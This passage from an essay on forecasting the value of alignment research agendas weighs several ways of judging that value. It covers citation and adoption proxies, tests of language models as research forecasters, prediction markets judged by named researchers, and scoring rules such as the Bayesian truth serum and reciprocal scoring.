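Before the 2014 Research Excellence Framework results came out, Mryglod, Kenna and colleagues used the h-index to predict them for biology, chemistry, physics and sociology departments in *Predicting results of the Research Excellence Framework using departmental h-Index* (2014). A department has an h-index of 50 if 50 of its papers have at least 50 citations each. In *Predicting Results of the Research Excellence Framework using Departmental h-Index — Revisited* (2015), they called their predictions "wildly inaccurate". The h-index correlated with the departments'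 overall scores, from 0.55 in physics to 0.84 in chemistry, but its correlation with whether a department would rise or fall in the rankings ranged from −0.15 to 0.26. With 25 to 32 departments per subject, none of the correlations with rises and falls is clearly different from zero.

A measure can get the overall ranking roughly right because strong departments usually stay strong. Someone choosing an alignment agenda has more use for a measure that predicts the kind of change the h-index failed to predict, such as a small agenda becoming important.

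These results come from a time when no one's funding depended on the h-index. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop, who favoured using it for funding, told the assessment's organizers that her calculation for all psychology departments had taken about three hours. Ralph Kenna, who helped make the predictions, feared that researchers would try to maximize their own h-index and called the idea a "torpedo to curiosity-driven research". An alignment researcher could get more citations by moving to the most crowded agenda, where one more person may add the least.

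### Adoption by AI companies

Adoption seems closer to value than citations, because a method cannot make deployed systems safer until somebody uses it. But companies also adopt methods that make products better or cheaper. Suppose there are 100 new methods, 25 of each type in the table.

| Type of method | Share adopted | Number adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Improves safety and helps sales | 90% | 22.5 |
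| Helps sales only | 80% | 20 |
| Improves safety only | 20% | 5 |
| Neither | 0% | 0 |

Half of all the methods improve safety, compared with 58% of the adopted ones, so adoption is only slight evidence of a safety benefit. It is much better evidence of a commercial benefit, which 89% of the adopted methods have. Companies also reject 20 of the 25 methods that improve only safety, so forecasters who believed in those methods would lose points.

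Five of the adopted methods in the table don't help sales, and all five improve safety. A better question for organizers to ask is therefore whether companies use a method despite a drawback, such as slower responses or a delayed release. This question would work less well once companies knew about it, because a company could run an expensive safety test and then ignore the result.

Measuring value by adoption may also count a harm as a benefit. Training on human feedback spread through the industry partly because it made chatbots popular, which is what its critics object to. A count of the companies using it would be the same whether Christiano or Habryka was right about its effects.

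Patents cite the research they build on, so they provide some large-scale data on how long adoption takes. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) cites earlier studies of late-recognized papers in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science, which found that the wait for a first patent citation had shortened in recent years. Part of that trend could be an illusion, because recent papers have not been out long enough to show a long wait.

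### Awards, follow-on funding and replication

Small panels decide awards, usually soon after the work appears, so awards have the weaknesses of other panel judgments without the benefit of hindsight. The two NeurIPS committees rarely picked out the same papers, so a forecaster who failed to predict one committee's choices may still have judged the papers' value correctly.

Follow-on funding shows that a funder looked at the early results and wanted more. But funders also watch one another, and researchers with a large grant can hire people who write good applications for the next one. If several funders rely on the same adviser, their grants may all reflect that adviser's opinion.

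Of these stand-ins for value, replication remains the most reliable when researchers aim for it, because making work repeatable requires describing it clearly and checking it carefully. But replication tests whether a finding is true, not whether it is important. Even if the finding that linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests replicated perfectly, people could still disagree about whether either method was worth years of research.

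### Language models as forecasters of research

Since 2025, several teams have tested whether language models can forecast research. They needed hundreds of questions with known answers, so they all had to choose outcomes that resolve quickly.

| Work | What the model has to predict | What counts as the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Which of two methods performs better | The method that wins on more benchmarks in one paper |
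| Mule and colleagues | Which of two methods does better on a given benchmark | The method with the higher score |
| Tian and colleagues | Where a research area is heading and what to work on | Targets based on papers published after a cutoff date |
| Li and colleagues | Which ideas researchers will publish next | A matching paper within about three months |
| Trehan and Chopra | Which next step a project should take | The step its authors recommended |

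In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs it chose the winner 77% of the time, compared with about 52% before training.

They also gave 45 of the pairs to 25 experts in language processing, five for each topic. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs and the model was right on 29, a gap that could easily be luck. On unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen in training, the model was right 63.6% of the time.

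*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards. A small model with 8 billion parameters reached 77.1% accuracy after training, while GPT-5, without that training, reached 61.1%. But the main test was not strictly a forecast, because its ideas came from the same years as the training examples. Many of the pairs were also far apart in performance, which made them easier to judge.

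*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) set models 500 broader tasks, such as ranking research directions for a team or identifying the bottleneck in an area. Most looked three or six months ahead, and the models could consult only papers from before the cutoff date. Giving GPT-5.2 the tools of a research agent raised its persuasiveness score from 0.69 to about 0.74, but its agreement with later research rose only from 0.62 to about 0.64. With another model, GLM-4.6, the two gains were similar.

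In one case, an agent based on the model Qwen3 ranked work on evaluating embodied AI last because the tools for it were immature, but the answer key ranked it first. The agent scored 0.20 for agreement with later research, although immature tools can be a good reason to wait.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which models proposed five ideas at a time, in 52 areas of machine learning at 12 monthly cutoffs, and another model judged whether any later paper matched them. When the models worked from a summary of recent research, Qwen2.5-14B had at least one match in 95% of cases, compared with 76% for GPT-4.1, but its ideas were also vaguer. Across the models tested for this, the vaguest ideas found a match about 41% of the time and the most specific about 21%. Larger areas also produce more papers that might match.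 Li and colleagues state that their test doesn't measure scientific value.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, come closest to testing problem choice. They took 80 pairs of next steps for 19 recent projects. One step in each pair was recommended by the project's own authors, and the other came from a similar paper. They avoided citations as a target because these partly reflect the fame of authors and laboratories. Eight models saw each pair in both orders and chose the project authors' step both times in 45% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. In a small pilot, people who saw each pair in only one order chose that step 61.1% of the time.

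Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as objectively correct, and the data support their caution. Always choosing the step whose wording was closer to the project's description would have matched the authors' choice in 80% of pairs, more than any model did. A model could therefore score well by recognizing which step belongs to a project, without being able to judge which step is worth doing.

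All five tests can be resolved quickly because their questions are about what will work, what people will study or what they plan to do. In 2024, a forecaster could probably have done well on a test like Tian's or Li's by predicting the wave of work on sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind's interpretability team later suspected was an over-investment. A question like those Wen and colleagues used would have been more useful. "Will a sparse autoencoder or a linear probe be better at detecting harmful requests?" can be answered within months, and the answer helped change the team's priorities. The team still had to use its judgement to conclude from the result that people should work on something else.

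### What proxies could settle about agenda X

Two people who count citations in the same database on the same day get the same number, whatever they think of the research agenda, and no panel can match that consistency. Proxies also take so little work that evaluators can use them on hundreds of projects, and forecasters get results soon enough to learn from their mistakes while they still remember why they made them.

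These advantages can make up for a weak connection to value, up to a point. Suppose that a forecaster's predictions correlate at 0.5 with true value, a proxy correlates with it at 0.3, and the two are otherwise unrelated. The predictions and the proxy will then correlate at only 0.15, and it takes about 178 cases to distinguish this from luck at two standard errors. If panels of nine judges gave the verdicts instead, about 23 verdicts would be enough, provided the judges correlate at 0.2 with one another and share no bias. Those verdicts would cost about $1.1 million, while the 178 proxy measurements might cost less than a single verdict. But the list for 2026 has only 40 agendas, so to get 178 cases the organizers would have to ask about individual projects or papers. More cases also won't correct the scores of forecasters who are simply good at predicting what becomes popular, and will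 make those forecasters look better.

For agenda X, proxies could show by about 2030 whether outsiders had replicated its main results, whether companies used its methods at some cost to themselves, and whether researchers elsewhere relied on its tools. Reliance on its tools largely answers the separate question about value to the field. Replication and company use cover some of the facts behind B₁, the benefits in the world where people pursued the agenda. Company use is also weak evidence about H₁, the harms in that world, if the worry is that the agenda sped up AI capabilities.

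None of these stand-ins provides evidence about B₀ or H₀, because a count of the companies that use agenda X's methods is the same whatever would have happened without the agenda. Counting the companies that use agenda Y's methods doesn't help either, because it shows what Y achieved with its own people and money, not what it would have achieved with X's.

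## Forecasting what later evaluators will conclude

A panel can at least estimate what would have happened without agenda X, but it won't meet until January 2037 and can judge only a few agendas. A funder who wants an opinion on many agendas now can name the panel and the question it will answer, then ask people to forecast its verdict on every agenda. Years later the panel evaluates a random sample of the agendas, and the funder pays the forecasters according to their scores on that sample.

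### Paying for 200 forecasts with 10 verdicts

Suppose there are 200 questions and the funder can afford 10 verdicts. At the earlier estimate of $46,000 per full panel verdict, 10 verdicts cost $460,000 and 200 would cost $9.2 million. If the judge evaluated all 200 questions, the funder would pay each forecaster $10 × (1 − Brier penalty) per question. With only 10 verdicts, the funder pays 20 times as much for each of the 10 questions drawn and nothing for the others.

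The table shows what a forecaster can expect per question if she believes the judge will say yes with probability 0.7.

| She reports | Expected penalty | All 200 evaluated | 10 evaluated, payments × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | $7.50 | 1/20 × $150 = $7.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | $7.90 | 1/20 × $158 = $7.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | $7.50 | 1/20 × $150 = $7.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | $7.00 | 1/20 × $140 = $7.00 |

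The multiplier of 20 cancels the one-in-twenty chance of evaluation, so she still does best by reporting 0.7. If all 200 questions are like this one and independent, she earns $1,580 on average by reporting honestly under either scheme.

But luck matters more with so few verdicts, as it did with the panel's 12. The standard deviation of her earnings rises from about $26 to $116. The overconfident rival who always says 0.9 beats her about 15% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% of the time with 200 verdicts.

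The funder has to draw the 10 questions after forecasting closes, and if the forecasts influence the draw, it has to adjust the payments. Suppose it doubles the chance of evaluation, to one in ten, for any agenda with a forecast above 0.5, because those look more interesting. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.4 now expects $7.60 if she reports 0.4 and $14.96 if she reports 0.51. If the funder also cuts the multiplier to 10 for those agendas, she expects only $7.48 from reporting 0.51, so she does better to report what she believes. A funder can therefore check important agendas more often, as long as it lowers the multiplier in proportion.

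Ozzie Gooen, who was building a forecasting tool, proposed this arrangement in 2018 and called it prediction-augmented evaluation. In his example, a trusted reviewer scores research papers from 1 to 10 but has far too many to review. Other people get a month to predict her scores for 100 papers, and she then reviews 10 of them, chosen at random. With 400 hours, she can spend 40 hours on each of the 10 instead of 4 hours on each of the 100. Forecasters could also write up evidence to help her, though Gooen recognized that this might bias her. For evaluations several years away, he preferred an organization to a single person, who might lose interest or be unable to do the work.

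The economist Robin Hanson published a similar idea for scientific papers one day later, by coincidence. Each paper would have a small chance of being evaluated by historians of science in, say, 30 years, and people could trade on the result in the meantime. The historians would consider how influential the paper had been and how influential it would have been with more attention.

### Predicting one researcher's conclusions

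*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) describes a test of the idea that year by a group that included Gooen's forecasting platform, Foretold. The evaluator was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the factual claims in books. She chose 10 claims from a history of the industrial revolution, including one that Britain's legal climate had favoured industry more than continental Europe's. She spent three minutes on each and wrote down how likely she thought it was to be accurate. Forecasters then predicted what she would think after about 45 minutes of research. The organizers drew 8 of the 10 claims at random, and she spent six hours investigating them.

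The 19 main forecasters came mostly from effective altruism circles and forecasting sites. Their average forecast scored roughly as well as giving 70% to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates scored about as badly as giving 5% to such an event. So did the forecasts of a second group, whom the organizers hired on a website for small online jobs. The second group hadn't been told who the judge would be, but they also put in less effort, so it isn't clear how much not knowing the judge affected their scores.

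A combined forecast cost 20% more per question than asking Van Nostrand, and *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) puts forecasting's return per unit of resources at 72% of the return from her own research. These figures imply that the forecasters supplied about 86% of the information that she did. Most of that information came from the first two forecasts on each question, so a much smaller group might have done nearly as well. But the later forecasters could see the earlier forecasts and may have stayed close to them.

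The evidence is encouraging but fragile. There were only eight verdicts, and two smaller earlier trials had gone poorly. Some of the improvement may have come just from the forecasters being less certain than Van Nostrand had been after three minutes. Before deciding, she also read the forecasters' factual notes, with their opinions removed, so the forecasters could influence the verdict they were predicting. She gave similar answers when she reread her notes a week later, which shows that she was consistent, but not that another researcher would have agreed.

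### Betting on the UK's research assessment

Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, tested forecasts against the 2014 Research Excellence Framework, an evaluation run independently of their experiment. Shortly before the results came out, they ran a two-week market on the scores of 33 chemistry departments. They invited researchers and PhD students from chemistry departments across the country, and 16 took part. Each received points worth £30 to bet on which of eight ranges a department's score would fall into. Before trading, participants filled in a survey with their own guesses.

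| Predictor | Correlation with the 2014 scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Market prices | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Average of the survey answers | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Survey, weighted by how well people said they knew each department | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Scores in the previous assessment, in 2008 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

With 33 departments, these differences are too small to show which method is best. The market did about as well as using the previous results as the forecast. Anybody could look those results up for free, including the traders, so the traders' success may not show much independent judgement. Forecasters judging an alignment agenda begun in 2026 would have no previous evaluation of it to look up.

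The market's predictions were closer to the actual scores than the survey's, partly because of the organizers' starting prices. All eight ranges began at the same price, which amounts to predicting a score of 2.75 for every department, and the weaker departments' actual scores were close to that. More than half of the departments had four traders or fewer, and the predictions for the two that had none stayed at 2.75. Traders ranked Liverpool in the middle, but it came second.

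Universities could choose which researchers to submit, and the more selective departments scored higher than survey respondents had expected. The share of staff submitted had a correlation of −0.68 with the amount by which the score exceeded the survey forecast. Someone who knew which departments planned to leave out their weaker researchers could therefore have improved on the survey without any knowledge of chemistry. The market prices did not clearly show the same error.

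Munafo and colleagues suggested that a future assessment could examine a random subset of departments and use a market for the rest. They didn't recommend replacing the assessment altogether, because a real result is needed to settle the market and universities would object to losing money over a predicted score. They also hoped to run a market on philosophy departments but could not recruit any philosophers.

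A later project at Bristol tried to predict grades for individual pieces of research, which is harder than predicting departments' averages. Thomson's *Can prediction markets be used to help assess research quality?* reports six markets at three universities, covering 170 papers and other outputs. The traders worked in the departments concerned. Official grades for individual outputs are not public, so the team compared the market prices with grades from practice panels that the departments had set up.

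The correlation was 0.48. The average quality scores of the two NeurIPS committees correlated at 0.55, so these markets agreed with a panel almost as well as a second panel might have. Thomson also reports an accuracy of over 70%, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many outputs received the most common grade. Markets with more participants and more trades tended to agree better with the panels.

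The average market had 13 participants, who each spent 1 hour 50 minutes on 28 outputs, or about 50 minutes of staff time per output. Some university staff doubted that this was any more efficient than a small panel. Thomson advised letting a machine learning model pick out the obviously good and bad outputs, running markets on the rest, and sending an output to a panel if the two methods disagreed. This would use the panel's time well, but the funder would still need to send it some randomly chosen outputs. Otherwise traders would be forecasting only the verdicts on disputed work, and nobody would discover the cases in which the model and the market agreed but were both wrong.

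### LessWrong's annual vote

LessWrong members vote each year on which posts from one or two years earlier have proved most valuable. According to LessWrong, they spend two weeks nominating posts, four weeks reviewing them and two weeks on the final vote. The site's staff added prediction markets to keep the review in people's minds all year. When a post reaches a score of 100 in readers' everyday votes, a program opens a market on Manifold where people bet play money, called mana, on whether the post will be among the year's top fifty.

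Every market starts at 14%, because 364 posts from 2024 reached that score and 50 is about 14% of 364. If nobody trades, the price stays there, whatever the post is about. One regular trader looked for untouched markets on fundraising appeals, April Fools' jokes and death notices, and bet against them. A "no" bet at the starting price costs 86 mana and pays 100 if correct, a profit of only 14 mana.

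Even a market with trades may reflect only one person's opinion. In Manifold's *Will "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" make the top fifty*, one person had moved the price to 24% with 10 mana. According to Manifold's *Track Record and Accuracy*, prices on the site stop getting more reliable once a market has somewhere between 10 and 20 traders. In June 2026, 26 of the 40 largest review markets listed by Manifold had fewer than 10 traders.

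There is some evidence on how accurate the prices are. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026) covers 366 review markets that have resolved, 18% of them to yes. It compares their average Brier penalty with that of someone who gives every post the same 18%:

skill = 1 − Brier / (0.18 × 0.82)

A skill of 0 means the prices did no better than this constant forecast, and 1 means they were perfect. The markets scored 0.12 three days after opening, 0.21 halfway through and 0.44 three days before the result. These scores imply correlations of at least 0.34, 0.46 and 0.66 between prices and outcomes. The last score is not very impressive, because by then traders could read the nominations and reviews. The first score is the relevant one for anyone deciding what to read or work on now.

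The analysis excluded markets with fewer than three traders, including those in which nobody had traded. A reader pointed out that this filter depends on the final number of traders, which nobody could have known at the time of the forecast, and the analyst accepted the criticism. Still, this is a much larger set of resolved forecasts about intellectual value than any panel has produced, and the prices contained some information within days. But the judges are the forum's readers, so a trader may do well just by knowing what they like.

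### Alignment researchers as judges

In *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work* (2022), John Wentworth, who leads the natural abstractions agenda, complained that nearly all alignment markets were about how soon AI would reach some level of ability, which made little difference to his daily decisions. He wanted to know which recent interpretability papers would look correct and valuable a year or two later, and which ideas he would wish he had dropped sooner. He suggested that researchers write such questions, promise to answer them in a few years, and let other people bet on the answers.

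The LessWrong user tailcalled took up the idea in October 2022. In the first markets, traders bet on whether tailcalled would think, four years later, that a given research programme had achieved something important. The verdicts were due on October 20, 2026, and the table shows the prices on June 9, 2026.

| Programme | What it studies | Traders | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief state geometry | How networks represent their uncertainty about what produced their data | 24 | 24% |
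| Brain-like AGI | How to make an AI safe if it learns and forms motives as a brain does | 20 | 22% |
| Shard theory | How training gives a system many separate, situation-dependent values | 22 | 14% |
| Natural abstractions | Whether different minds converge on the same concepts | 31 | 13% |
| Infrabayesianism | How to reason well when the world is too complex for any of one's hypotheses | 22 | 10% |

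At these prices, the expected number of yes verdicts is 0.83 out of five. If the verdicts are independent, there is a 40% chance that all five are no, so even that result would be little evidence against the prices.

tailcalled explained the judging in more detail in *Will tailcalled think that the Natural Abstractions alignment research program has achieved*, where the price had been 27% in September 2024. The test was whether there had been any important good results since 2022, which is a question about gross results and not about the difference the programme made. Unless the answer was obvious, tailcalled expected to consult researchers such as Wentworth or Steven Byrnes. Both would have useful knowledge, but Wentworth would be advising on his own agenda, and Byrnes is the main researcher behind the brain-like AGI programme.

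When a trader asked what would happen if the research moved in a new direction, tailcalled answered that pointing to a good new direction could count as an achievement. This answer made a yes resolution more likely, although the research itself had not changed. Another trader considered betting up to 50,000 mana on no, but first wanted to talk to tailcalled about "their current feelings on this".

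Manifold's *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* has more detailed criteria. It concerns an Alignment Research Center agenda that tries to formalize arguments that make a conclusion plausible without proving it, so that researchers can work out why a model makes a prediction. The market resolves to yes if a substantial advance is publicly clear on January 1, 2027. A broadly useful technique for detecting abnormal model behavior would count, but not one that works only in toy examples. A mathematical success with no direct use for alignment would not count either, so the market could penalize a good theoretical agenda for being slow.

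One way for the market to resolve yes is for Paul Christiano to state publicly that the research has substantially advanced alignment. Christiano founded the center, so his optimism about his own agenda could settle the question. The market's creator promised not to bet because resolving it would be somewhat subjective. In September 2025 the price was 26%, but only five people had traded, for a total of 51 mana.

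The researcher Jacob Pfau made himself the judge of the Manifold market *In 2025, will I believe that aligning automated AI research AI should*, which asked whether he would want the largest share of the AI safety field to focus on aligning AI systems that do AI research. He sold his stake before deciding, and resolved the market to no. He still thought the problem very important, but doubted that it could absorb as many researchers as interpretability. He also thought it would be harmful if enough people moved into AI control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned) to outnumber interpretability researchers.

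But interpretability might help align AI researchers, in which case his answer could arguably have been yes. Pfau decided the question meant something narrower, and called it "very hard" to resolve. Traders who correctly predicted his opinion of every research area could still have lost, because the result depended on how he categorized the areas.

Markets judged by a famous person attract more traders. Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* had 108 traders. OpenAI had set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. The market was to resolve according to the opinion of Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists. When someone asked whether the main problems were those that OpenAI saw or those that Yudkowsky saw, the creator chose Yudkowsky's. The market would be void if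 Yudkowsky died.

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024. Under the market's terms, it would then resolve to no unless Yudkowsky thought the team had already succeeded. He had not given a verdict, so the market's creator inferred one from a post Yudkowsky had shared and invited him to object. The inference was surely right, but the market ended because OpenAI disbanded the team, and traders learned nothing about the quality of the team's research.

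Pfau's Manifold market, *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*, led to a dispute. He promised to ask Richard Ngo, who had made the prediction, whether it had come true. If Ngo didn't reply, Pfau would resolve the market to his own probability. Pfau was also the second-largest holder of yes shares, and when he called a new paper strong evidence, another trader accused him of stretching the criteria. Pfau replied that Ngo would decide if possible, and that he would sell his shares first if the price was still between 20% and 80%.

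The two also disagreed about what it meant to outperform human reviewers. Pfau meant the typical review of a typical paper. The other trader thought much of peer review's value came from catching serious flaws in the few papers that had them, and compared an AI that couldn't do this to a bomb detector that always reads "no bomb". In May 2025 the price was 70%, with 132 traders, some of whom had probably interpreted the question differently from others.

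Some organizers avoid these problems by doing without a judge. In October 2025, the startup Geodesic let traders help choose its alignment projects. The markets in its *AI Safety Research Futarchy* resolved based on upvotes, finished papers, conference acceptances and citations. These outcomes are easier to settle, but using them brings back the weaknesses of proxy measures.

### What a price means

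Suppose that agenda X is worthwhile with probability w. If it is worthwhile, the judge will say yes with probability a, and if it isn't, the judge will say yes with probability b. A market on the verdict should then settle at

price = a × w + b × (1 − w)

and someone who knows a and b can work backwards:

w = (price − b) / (a − b)

With a = 0.7 and b = 0.4, a price of 0.55 implies w = 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5. If a and b are equal, the judge is as likely to approve of a worthless agenda as of a worthwhile one, and the price contains no information about w.

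When a and b are close, small errors change w a lot. In the example, if the price rises from 0.55 to 0.60, w rises from 0.50 to 0.67. If the price stays at 0.55 but b is 0.5 instead of 0.4, w falls to 0.25. A thin market in which one person's 10 mana can move the price by ten points is useless for this calculation.

tailcalled's market on natural abstractions shows how much depends on the judge. A price of 13% looks like a poor opinion of the research. If tailcalled is easy to convince, with a = 0.7 and b = 0.1, it does imply that w is only 5%. But if tailcalled is very hard to impress, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, the same price implies that w is 53%.

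The judge's verdict may not be very informative either. With a = 0.7, b = 0.4 and w = 0.5, a yes raises the probability that the agenda was worthwhile from 50% to 64%, and a no lowers it to 33%. A market on the verdict can only give people that information earlier, so even a perfect forecast would leave them quite uncertain about whether the agenda was worthwhile.

Nobody can measure a and b directly, because that would require knowing the true value of a set of agendas. A second judge helps a little. If half of all agendas are worthwhile and two such judges decide independently, they will agree 55% of the time. Two judges who say yes to 55% of agendas without looking at them will agree 50.5% of the time. A large gap between a and b would make the judges agree often, but so could a shared bias.

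A funder might not need the exact value of w and could simply pick the agendas with the highest prices. This works if a and b are the same for every agenda and a is larger than b, because the price then rises with w. It can fail badly if the judge has favourites:

| | w | a | b | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda the judge likes | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| Agenda the judge dislikes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 |

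The funder would choose the first agenda, although the second is four times as likely to be worthwhile.

### Should traders study the research or the judge?

The trader who wanted to ask about tailcalled's feelings was being sensible. Knowledge of the judge can be worth more in such a market than knowledge of the research. Suppose that an agenda is as likely to be worthwhile as not, and that the judge is as likely to favour its school of research as to oppose it. The judge says yes with these probabilities:

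| | Judge favours the school | Judge opposes the school |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda is worthwhile | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Agenda is not worthwhile | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Averaged over the judge's sympathies, a is 0.7 and b is 0.4, as before. A forecaster who knows nothing forecasts 0.55 and expects a Brier penalty of 0.2475. One who knows only whether the agenda is worthwhile forecasts 0.7 or 0.4 and lowers the expected penalty by 0.0225. One who knows only the judge's sympathies forecasts 0.8 or 0.3 and lowers it by 0.0625, almost three times as much. It is also much easier to find out what the judge thinks of a school than whether an agenda will work.

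Drawing judges at random after forecasting closes, the remedy described earlier, would change these incentives. If the pool of judges were split equally between the two sides, only knowledge of the research would lower the penalty, and it would still lower it by 0.0225. Each of the alignment markets described above instead named one person as judge, whose writings were often public.

The precaution will matter more as forecasts become easier to produce. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 essay, reports that AI systems built for forecasting now rival the best human forecasters. These systems could trade in the many markets that now have no traders. Gooen hoped for this in 2018, when he suggested training AI systems on people's forecasts. But an AI can also read everything a named judge has written, and it may learn to imitate the judge's opinions more easily than it learns which research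 is valuable.

The best reply to the objection is that a judge in 2036 will know things that nobody knows in 2026. If ten years of evidence raise a to 0.9 and lower b to 0.2, knowing whether the agenda is worthwhile lowers the penalty by 0.1225, more than five times as much as before. Forecasters then have a much stronger incentive to study the research. Samantha's 40-hour reviews also strengthen this incentive, because a judge who investigates thoroughly is harder to predict from reputation alone. This reply applies to disagreements about facts, but not to disagreements about how much importance or novelty should count.

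Gooen argues in *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* that the judge doesn't need to know more than the forecasters. He points out that if the forecasters are well calibrated, new evidence won't change the judge's estimate on average. Suppose the forecasters' shared estimate is 0.3. A judge who learns nothing new will answer 0.3, while one who discovers the whole truth will answer 1 for 30% of such questions and 0 for the rest, which also averages 0.3. The extra research makes the judge's answer more variable without changing the best forecast. Gooen therefore thinks the judge's main job could be to check that the forecasts were calibrated.

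His arithmetic is correct, but the calibration is in doubt for forecasts of research value. If everybody overrates interpretability in the same way, a judge who reads only what they wrote will probably overrate it too, and they will all receive good scores. Only evidence from outside the forecasters' discussion can reveal this error, so a well-informed judge is worth the extra cost, at least for the few agendas in the random audit.

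One commenter on the Van Nostrand experiment argued that knowledge gives a forecaster an advantage only if others don't have it yet and the judge will discover it later. For example, a researcher who knows that an agenda's main experiment has an unnoticed flaw should bet against the agenda only if she expects the panel to notice the flaw or can point it out to them herself.

The same commenter raised the harder problem that a forecaster who is sure the judge is biased still has to predict the biased verdict, and gets no credit for saying it is wrong. The organizers considered asking forecasters for two numbers, a prediction of Van Nostrand's conclusion and their own opinion of the claim. Someone who predicts her conclusion accurately and still disagrees with it probably understands her reasons and has found something she missed. But her verdict can be used to score only the prediction.

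## Scoring forecasters against one another when no verdict will come

A market on a panel's verdict works only if somebody pays for the panel and the forecasters can wait for it. A funder who can't arrange that can compare a forecast with little except other people's forecasts. Peer-based scoring, which makes this comparison, is cheap and gives results within days. It can also handle questions that no panel could settle by observation, such as what the people on agenda X would have achieved elsewhere. The difficulty is rewarding forecasters for agreeing with one another without teaching them to say whatever everyone else says.

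### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme rewards two people when their answers match. Lehmann traces it to a 2004 computer game in which two strangers saw the same picture and scored if they typed the same label. The game was a cheap way to label pictures, but it gave players no reason to share unusual knowledge. A player who recognized an Iberian lynx was better off typing "lynx", because the other player probably wouldn't know the species.

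Suppose a funder asks two researchers for the chance that agenda X is worthwhile and pays each of them $10 × (1 − the squared difference between their answers). One of them knows about a failed experiment and believes the chance is 0.2. She expects the other, who hasn't heard about it, to say 0.6. She therefore expects to earn $8.40 if she says 0.2 and $10 if she says 0.6, so the funder is in effect offering her $1.60 to keep quiet about the experiment.

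People can also agree on an answer without looking at the question. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which people recruited online played many rounds of a game. Each player saw a private signal and earned money according to how their report compared with other players' reports. The players soon settled on false reports that paid better than honest ones, while a group that received a flat fee was more honest. However, the game made cheating unusually easy and telling the truth took no work, so the flat fee had an advantage it wouldn't have in a forecasting contest.

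### The truth serum

In 2004 the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed a way to reward opinions that are unpopular but honest, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an opinion and also predicts what share of the others will hold each opinion. The opinion then scores

ln(share who hold it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric one. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares. If 30% of researchers say that an agenda has a fatal flaw and people had predicted 10%, each of the 30% scores ln 3 = 1.10, although most of their colleagues disagree with them.

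The serum relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose everyone knows that an agenda is equally likely to be strong, in which case 70% of researchers who examine it will find it promising, or weak, in which case 20% will. A researcher who finds it promising now thinks it is strong with probability 0.78 and expects 59% of her colleagues to agree with her. One who doesn't find it promising expects only 34% to like it. Each of them therefore thinks that the group as a whole will underestimate how common their own opinion is. In a large group of honest people, they can expect these scores for the opinion they report:

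| Real opinion | Reports "promising" | Reports "not promising" |
|---|---|---|
| Promising | 0.12 | −0.29 |
| Not promising | −0.37 | 0.08 |

Honesty scores higher in both rows, but the calculation doesn't depend on whether the agenda is strong. If 70% of researchers find it promising because a famous person praised it, when only 20% would have otherwise, the table is the same. The serum can get people to report an opinion they were hiding, whatever caused them to hold it.

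Most experiments on the serum have not really tested its incentives, because the experimenters told participants that honest answers would earn the most and did not explain the scoring. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, and it often works. In one set of experiments, people who got this message claimed to recognize fewer made-up names. There is some evidence for the serum itself from a version without the message, in which people saw only their scores after each answer and their false claims still became rarer as the survey went on.

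The serum did much worse in a study of long-term energy prices. Experts who predicted that the oil price in Australia would rise by 11% to 25% got a high score, as did those who predicted a rise of 51% or more, but those who chose the range in between got a negative score. No oil price could justify that pattern, so at least one of the serum's assumptions must have been wrong. Judging research value is more like forecasting the oil price than recognizing a name, because people have to work out an answer instead of reporting one they already have.

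### Predicting another group's median

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a simpler scheme. The organizers divide good forecasters into two separate teams and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Forecasters who think the other team will research the question carefully can best predict its median by giving their own best guess at the truth.

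The scheme also has bad equilibria. If all the forecasters expect each other to answer zero, each scores best by answering zero. Karger and colleagues show that, in a simple model, this equilibrium stops being stable if at least one forecaster always researches the question carefully, the others know it, and they all expect careful research to lead to the same answer. The last condition is hard to meet when forecasters disagree about alignment.

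Private knowledge is a problem here too, and the proposed remedy is large teams. A 50-person team whose members each have an independent 10% chance of finding some obscure fact will miss it only 0.5% of the time, so a forecaster on the other team can safely use it. But a team of 12 will miss it 28% of the time. A small field has few people who could find a flaw in a proof, so anyone who finds one will often have reason to keep it out of her forecast.

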